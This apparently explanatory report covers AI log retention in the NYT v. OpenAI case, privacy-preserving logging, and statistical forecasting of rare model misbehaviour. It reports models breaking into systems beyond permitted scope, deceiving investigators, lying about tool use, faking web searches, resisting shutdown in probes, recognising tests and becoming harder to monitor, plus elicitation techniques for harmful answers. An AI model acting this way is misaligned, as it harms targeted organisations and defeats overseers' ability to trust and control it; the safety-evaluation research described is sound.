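OpenAI faced that choice in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles, and other news organisations joined in. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the consumer versions of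 ChatGPT, ChatGPT Team and the ordinary API. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

In a court filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people without evidence that such a broad measure was necessary. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

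That inference is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many such users there were, and the order covered everyone. Comparing deleted chats with kept ones could answer that question. In August, Wang approved a plan for OpenAI to sample certain chats marked for deletion, after which the parties would privately discuss what the results meant for the order (MLex, *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge*, 2025).

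The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October and agreed to by both sides, released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September, except the output of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

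So a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 still existed in October, after the order had ended. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. They asked for 120 million in July 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI drew this sample at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

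Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judges considered that conversations without any copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. They also found that three safeguards protected users well enough: the logs were cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricted what the lawyers could do with the data. Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026) reports that the publishers' lawyers could search all the conversations but not copy or print those unrelated to the case.

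OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer private conversations, but the publishers could not have checked the search or looked for copying that the search terms missed. The same problem arises whenever a company under investigation offers to search its own logs and report the results.

Even the full sample could include only conversations that had not been deleted. According to Belanger, the publishers alleged that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. They also said it took them 11 months to learn that the deletion was continuing. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats.

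Suppose that 300,000 of 30 million conversations, or 1%, reproduced an article. If users deleted two-thirds of those and one-third of the others, 19.9 million conversations would remain, and 100,000 of them, or about 0.5%, would contain a reproduced article. A random sample of the remaining conversations would then show about half the true rate, however large the sample was.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, and postponed deciding whether to penalise the company (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers requested sanctions again on 9 July. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable (CADE, *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*, 2026). OpenAI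 replied that the allegations were "blatantly false" and that the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026).

MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* describes one of the publishers' claims, that OpenAI still has tens of billions of logs but made them impossible to search by compressing them. A rule that specifies only how long to keep records would not prevent this, so it should also require the company to keep them in a searchable form.

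### Ways to keep less

A company can reduce the privacy risk without deleting whole records, but each method loses something that an investigator might need.

Redaction at capture removes names, card numbers and similar details before the software writes the record, so nobody can later steal or recover them. Removing dates from the coffee shop's log would delete the fact that the machine had arrived 46 days earlier, which made the refund a mistake. A recruiter who strips out applicants' names can no longer test whether the names affected the model's assessments. Re-running also becomes less reliable, because the model would receive different text from the original. In the copyright case, the publishers alleged, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, that OpenAI's redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and reporters, which were some of the details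 they most needed.

With pseudonyms, the shop replaces "customer 2207" with a code such as K93 and stores the list of codes elsewhere. An investigator can still see that K93 asked for three refunds in a week. But the text of a conversation may reveal who K93 is, and the GDPR generally still treats the records as personal data if the company can look up the code. Using a new code in each set of records protects customers more but stops investigators from following a customer across sets. Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big-City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the publishers, who said OpenAI's hashing of identifiers in the 20-million sample made specific conversations harder to track.

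If the shop deletes record 412 to honour a customer's request, the hash chain breaks, and an auditor can't easily distinguish the lawful deletion from tampering. The shop can avoid this by encrypting each customer's records with a separate key and computing the hashes from the encrypted text. To erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key. Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including those in old backups, but the hashes still match. The auditor can see that a record existed but not what it contained. The method fails if somebody has copied the key or saved the decrypted text. It can also erase too much, because destroying the customer's key makes the record of the mistaken refund unreadable along with every harmless chat. Using one key per conversation would allow narrower deletions, but the shop would have many more keys to manage.

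Tiered retention removes detail in stages. The shop might keep full transcripts for 90 days and then only metadata for two years. Under that schedule, Anthropic would have known in August that the January run took place and how long it lasted, but would have lost the chain of thought. The shop could reduce this loss by keeping a small random share of full transcripts for the whole two years, along with any flagged ones.

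Investigators who have only summaries depend on what the person or model that wrote them considered important at the time. METR would have had little chance of noticing the deception if it had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the malicious code submitted to Hugging Face. Keeping only hashes protects privacy better but preserves none of the text.

Restricting access can protect privacy without destroying evidence. The shop could keep the full transcripts encrypted for a year and require two people from outside the customer-service team to approve opening one. This would stop staff from casually reading customers' conversations, but a court could still order the shop to hand the transcripts over.

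### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic has built a tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), that lets researchers study users' conversations without seeing them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how it works. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant disagrees with the user at any point, and Claude answers every question about each conversation in a sample. The software counts the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers receive only the descriptions and the numbers.

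Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups use the tool in 2026. Each group's questions were run on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A Stanford lab found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. An Oxford lab found that warmth from Claude tended to accompany a positive mood in users. METR used conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its preliminary results suggest that newer models save users more time.

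Anthropic could review the groups' work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly those that described how users got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

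The tool's main scientific weakness is that its results depend on how questions are worded. If a question asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. In an example from the appendix, a question asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Researchers can't read the conversations to catch such mistakes, so the groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use, so some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users.

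The privacy protection worked better. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially for future studies.

That change would make the tool safer but less useful for finding rare harms. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, so the software would probably drop it or merge it into a larger cluster. The pilot also excluded customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and the API, where many companies run their agents. The method is good at showing how people commonly use a model, but an investigator who wants to know why one agent attacked one company still needs the transcript.

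### What investigators ask to see

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run every involved model in similar situations, obtain complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. They should also be able to have a model search the training data to count how often similar behaviour occurred. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Some of these checks would be impossible if a company deleted its training transcripts as soon as a model was finished. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

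Developers have several reasons to limit this access, some stronger than others. User privacy is a good reason to withhold customers' chats, but it matters much less for tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, where the agents were mostly working for the developer. Trade secrets are a better reason to control what investigators publish than what they see, since METR has already worked inside OpenAI's offices. Security is a serious concern if the model has just broken out of a test environment. Cost is the best argument against METR's most demanding request, which is to retrain a large model without some of its data. That could be extremely expensive, so investigators might have to settle for experiments on smaller models.

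### Logs as surveillance

A ChatGPT user named Hunt tried to intervene in the copyright case, arguing that the preservation order amounted to mass surveillance. *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* reports that Wang denied the request, writing that "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency". In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that police and private litigants will start asking OpenAI for chat histories, as they already do for search histories.

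Wang was right that preserving data is different from reading it. But McSherry worried about what others might do with the archive once it existed, and a judge in a copyright case can't promise that no other court will order its disclosure. People may also object when someone reads their data without a court order. In a proposed class action described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users allege that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

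Workers have a similar complaint. A good record of human oversight includes who approved each action and how long they took, and a manager could use it to rank or discipline staff. Article 12 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu edition) requires logs of face-recognition systems to identify the people who verified each match. The Act also requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but this notice doesn't stop an employer from using the logs for discipline. The GDPR offers more protection because it restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for.

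The shop can avoid much of the problem by deciding in advance which questions need names. To find out whether staff check refunds, a manager needs the approval times for the whole team. If half are under five seconds, the shop should probably redesign the approval screen, which it can do without knowing who was fastest. If a refund looks like fraud, someone may have to find out who approved it. The shop could require a written reason and a second person's agreement before revealing the name, and log each lookup where the workers' representatives can see it.

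## Predicting future behaviour from past records

A company with good records can also use them to estimate what its AI system will do next. The system may keep doing the same kind of work, do far more of it, or change, and the estimate requires different assumptions in each case.

| What the company wants to predict | Example | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The same system on the same kind of use | Next month's mistaken refunds | The system and the mix of requests stay the same, and the records represent both |
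| The same system at far larger scale | Dangerous answers in ten million conversations a day | The mix of requests stays the same, and the rarest cases follow a pattern already visible in a small sample |
| A changed system | Refunds after the shop replaces its model | The old records cover the situations the new system will meet and, for some methods, the actions it will take |

### The same system on the same kind of use

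The coffee shop's stratified sample gave an estimate of 432 mistakes in a month of 100,000 conversations. If the shop changes nothing and expects the same number of conversations next month, 432 is also its best forecast. The shop can confirm that the agent is the same by matching configuration manifests, but customers may behave differently. Suppose that 400 of the mistakes involve late returns, which make up 2% of conversations. If late returns rise to 5% after Christmas, the same agent will make about 1,000 such mistakes. If its records identify late returns, the shop can allow for this by applying a separate mistake rate to each type of request.

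Misbehaviour rates can vary over time even in a large service. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT each week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more between weeks under one model than it changed with the next model. OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks, so some of the variation may have come from these updates rather than from changes in users' behaviour.

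Test records are a weaker basis for a forecast than deployment records, because some failures appear only in real use, as Sheahan argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026).

### The same system at far larger scale

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million, and a team runs 10,000 tests. The probability that the team sees at least one dangerous answer is:

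$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

The team therefore has a 99% chance of a clean result. If the service then handles ten million conversations a day, it will give ten dangerous answers a day on average. By the rule of three, the clean result is also compatible with a rate of up to three in 10,000, or 3,000 dangerous answers a day.

The team could learn more from each test by asking how close the model came to a dangerous answer. A single refusal looks the same whether the model would refuse every time or only 999 times in 1,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the software always picked the most probable token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they drew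 10,000 random answers to each.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences between queries to forecast risks that no test has yet shown. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same distribution as real use.
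2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of one particular answer from its tokens.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

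If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, the fitted line is:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The highest score among $n$ queries should be roughly the one that a share $1/n$ of queries exceed. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The number of zeros in the denominator has halved from eight to four. A straight line on this scale means that it halves again whenever the number of queries rises tenfold, so the forecast is one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in ten for the worst of 100,000. The developer would learn that a user will probably find a fairly reliable way to get the dangerous answer, even though every test ended in a refusal.

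The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail forms a straight line on this plot. They support that choice by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink during training, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it.

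The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all $n$ queries:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The risk of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is dangerous. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure together have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a Claude model trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make each forecast, then compared it with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

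Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the rest must have missed by factors of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

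Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

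They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no test prompt had raised that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

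The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers violate this assumption when they learn from failed attempts. The line also depends on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can tilt it, and 1,000 queries may be too few to show the shape of the tail. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, but a forecast for billions of uses would need to extend it much further.

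### Estimating a small probability with fewer samples

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computing. Angell and colleagues reduce it by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They make this version by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one:

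$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousandth as likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer counts as 0.001, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.1/500, or one in 5,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

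The technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning before answering.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording had large effects. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19%. Because summarizing a request also changes its wording, a company that keeps only summaries of what users wrote can't use them to estimate such risks.

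### Reweighting old records for a changed system

Suppose that the shop wants to know how customers would react to a new agent. Off-policy evaluation applies the same kind of ratio to outcomes that the shop has already logged. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With $N$ logged cases, the estimated average outcome under the new policy is:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

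In case $i$, $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ is the action the old system took, and $r_i$ is the outcome. The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the new and old systems would choose that action.

Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 late returns and wants to predict how many customers would complain. For simplicity, each agent has the same probabilities in every case.

| Action | Old agent | New agent | Weight | Logged cases | Logged complaints | Reweighted complaints |
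|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 30% | 10% | 1/3 | 300 | 6 | 2 |
| Refuse | 60% | 60% | 1 | 600 | 120 | 120 |
| Refer to staff | 10% | 30% | 3 | 100 | 10 | 30 |

The old agent's decisions led to 136 complaints. The forecast for the new agent is 152, and the shop obtained this forecast without having the new agent deal with any customers.

The calculation requires the old probabilities, and the best time to log them is when the agent acts. If the provider later deletes the model, nobody can compute them exactly. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to reconstruct the probabilities with which a coaching system chose its tools and conversational style. For tools, the reconstructed probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size matters most for rare actions. If an action's true probability was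 5% and the reconstruction gives 20%, the action's weight will be a quarter of what it should be.

Reweighting fails completely for actions that the old system never took. If the new agent offers store credit in a fifth of cases and the old one never did, the log contains no customer reactions to store credit, and more conversations with the old agent would not add any. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps "audit blind spots" and propose covering them with a limited number of targeted trials, or probes.

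Their method chooses probes that make the combined data resemble what the new system will do. It measures the mismatch as follows:

$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

Here $d_{\text{new}}$ is the share of the new system's steps in which it will take action $a$ in situation $s$, and $q$ is the corresponding share in the logs and probes together. If the two shares match everywhere, the total is 1. If store credit makes up 20% of the new agent's actions but only 1% of the data, store credit alone adds 0.2²/0.01, or 4, to the total. Raising its share of the data to 10% reduces that to 0.4.

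The probes improved estimates in two simulated environments and in a driving study that used real logs from the robotaxi company Waymo. Language agents are harder to study this way because two conversations rarely present exactly the same situation. Running the probes would also require the shop to offer store credit to some real or simulated customers.

### Why long runs defeat reweighting

For an agent that takes many steps, the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step:

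$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that happened before the agent chose action $a_t$. Suppose the old agent gave every action in a logged run a probability of 50%, and the new agent would give each one 55%. The ratio of new to old probability is only 1.1 at each step, but over 50 steps it multiplies to about 117. If the new agent would give each action in a second run 45%, the ratio is 0.9 and the product is about 0.005. The first run would count about 23,000 times as much as the second, so an estimate from 1,000 logged runs could depend almost entirely on one or two of them.

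Analysts often cap the weights, as the health-coaching study did at 50. A cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because runs that should count 117 times count only 50 times. The study evaluated each turn separately and did not claim to estimate long-term results without bias.

Real agents can differ far more than those in this example. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents on tasks such as online shopping and answering questions from several documents. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Ordinary reweighting often ranked the agents in nearly the reverse of their true order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 (1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse).

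Liu and colleagues instead used the logs to train a world model, a program that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates a result, and the agent continues from there. This approach achieved an average rank correlation of 0.82.

The test was fairly easy, however, because five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often a random action replaced the agent's own choice. An agent that acts at random half the time is easier to tell from a good one than two competent agents are from each other. Although the method ranks agents, it does not reliably predict how often each will succeed, and errors in the world model can still build up over a long run.

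### Giving a new model recorded conversations

A developer that has the new model can avoid reweighting by having it respond to recorded situations. OpenAI researchers described this approach in a December 2025 blog post on "production evaluations", and Williams and colleagues reported a larger test in June 2026. They used a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, rather than investigating one incident as with the re-run refund.

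The researchers cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, discarded the old model's answer, and had the new model write another. AI graders then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of answers containing each kind as their forecast. After the new model's release, they applied the same graders to its real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Its results may not hold for those groups.

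The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
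| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools did well, anticipating a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall sharply but tripled, ending 21 times higher than predicted.

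The forecasts did better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations chosen because they had caused problems before. Across three releases, the rate of harmful content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in seven.

The study also compared the simulation with a harder-to-beat baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on the study's main overall score. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, it was closer for eight. Forecasts are most useful for behaviours that change this much, but a developer can't know before release which ones will.

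For the GPT-5.4 test, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the model was in use. They had not yet looked at the results, so the comparison was still fair. OpenAI calls the predictions pre-registered in its summary but does not mention the revision.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation, such as a web search that worked differently. These simulation differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in users' requests between models mattered less.

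Using recorded conversations also makes models less likely to recognise tests. A GPT-5.2 model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but that still would not reveal a failure that occurs only with new kinds of use.

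Outsiders can make such predictions from public data, though less accurately. Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent conversations.

### Agents with tools

A recorded conversation stops being a reliable guide once the new model responds differently, because the user's next message was a reply to the old answer. OpenAI simulated only one response per conversation, and early experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. For an agent, even one response can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the new agent opens a file the old one never opened, the log does not contain the result. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

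Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original run, so that identical tool calls could get identical results
- the code as it stood at the time, including files that nobody had yet added to its version history
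- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers then showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated run and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated runs, so a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed.

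GPT-5.4 misbehaved at close to its real rates when it repeated its own tasks in the simulation. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories, but the paper does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The evidence for agents is therefore weaker than the evidence for chat. The method also requires extensive records, and the researchers could use only the runs for which they had the complete state of the code.

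OpenAI has since used the approach on a newer model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may make Astra look better than it is, because OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. If graders rely on a model's reasoning to recognise deception, the drop in warnings could partly be due to graders missing more deception in Astra.

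### Incidents that the tests did not anticipate

Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the 2026 break-ins by Claude models. It had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and contained mixed signs of whether the environment was real or simulated. It had seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but its tests had not shown that they could become so severe.

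The tests also failed to settle the choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One had trained on extra exercises that rewarded it for stopping when a task was impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

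After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the missing features and ran it 150 times on each of several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These figures are not forecasts of how often the models will cause harm in use. A forecast also needs the number of uses and the share of them that create such a situation:

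$$\text{expected incidents} = \text{uses} \times P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation})$$

If one use in a million put Mythos 5.1 in a situation like this, ten million uses would produce about three incidents. If the share were one in 10,000, they would produce about 330. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise. It also thinks the 33% rate used here is probably too high for a fixed environment, because the AI program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly treated some part of the situation as fake.

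OpenAI took a similar approach after the Hugging Face attack. It built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the permitted target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence of progress on a known problem, but it doesn't show how Astra would behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

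Replaying ordinary chats would probably not have predicted these incidents either. The Claude break-ins happened during very long security tests, which few users' conversations resemble. After its own problems with long-running agents, OpenAI concluded that tests should match real use in both the kinds of task and the length of runs.

The transcript of the January break-in may have been the most useful record for predicting the Claude incidents, but Anthropic did not find it until August. If the company had searched its transcripts sooner, it could have built its new exercise from that run and tried it on later models before those models took the same kind of test.

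## What cannot be concluded when records are missing

The transcript of the January break-in still existed when Anthropic looked for it. Other records are permanently lost, and anyone who estimates a rate from the remaining ones has to assume something about those that are missing. Suppose a company's agents made 1,000,000 runs last month. The log holds 900,000 of them, and reviewers found all 900 violations in those runs. The obvious estimate is a rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 violations in total. Whether that estimate is right depends on why the other 100,000 runs are missing.

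### Three ways to lose a record

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Statisticians still use three categories of missing data that go back to that paper.

Records are "missing completely at random" if their contents have nothing to do with why they were lost. For example, the harness might discard one run in ten at random to save storage. The lost runs then resemble the others, and the estimate of 1,000 is right apart from a small sampling error.

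Records are "missing at random" if the chance of losing one depends only on things the company still knows. Suppose logging failed for ten days in the company's European data centre. Bills show 300,000 European runs, but the log holds only 200,000, with 550 violations, a rate of 0.275%. Applying that rate to the 100,000 lost runs adds 275 violations. With the 350 violations logged in the 700,000 runs elsewhere, the estimated total is 1,175. If the data centre had logged nothing all month, the company could not have made this correction, because it would have had no European rate to apply.

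Records are "missing not at random" if the chance of losing a record depends on its unseen contents, even after the company accounts for everything it knows. An agent that tries to break out of its container may crash the machine before the harness saves the record, and crashes did erase some of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face case. Suppose the log is missing about 10% of harmless runs and 60% of violations. The 900 violations in the log are then only 40% of the actual total of 2,250.

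### Why the log cannot reveal which case applies

The company can sometimes rule out the most convenient case. If European runs are missing more often than others, the loss was not completely random. But no test on the surviving records can establish whether violations were more likely to disappear than comparable harmless runs. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved this by splitting any model of the data into two factors:

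$$f(y_o, y_m, r) = f(y_o, r) \times f(y_m \mid y_o, r)$$

Here $y_o$ is the recorded data, $y_m$ is the missing data, and $r$ is the pattern of gaps. An analyst can test only the first factor against the recorded data. Replacing the second factor with one in which lost runs behave like comparable recorded runs therefore would not change how well the model fits the log.

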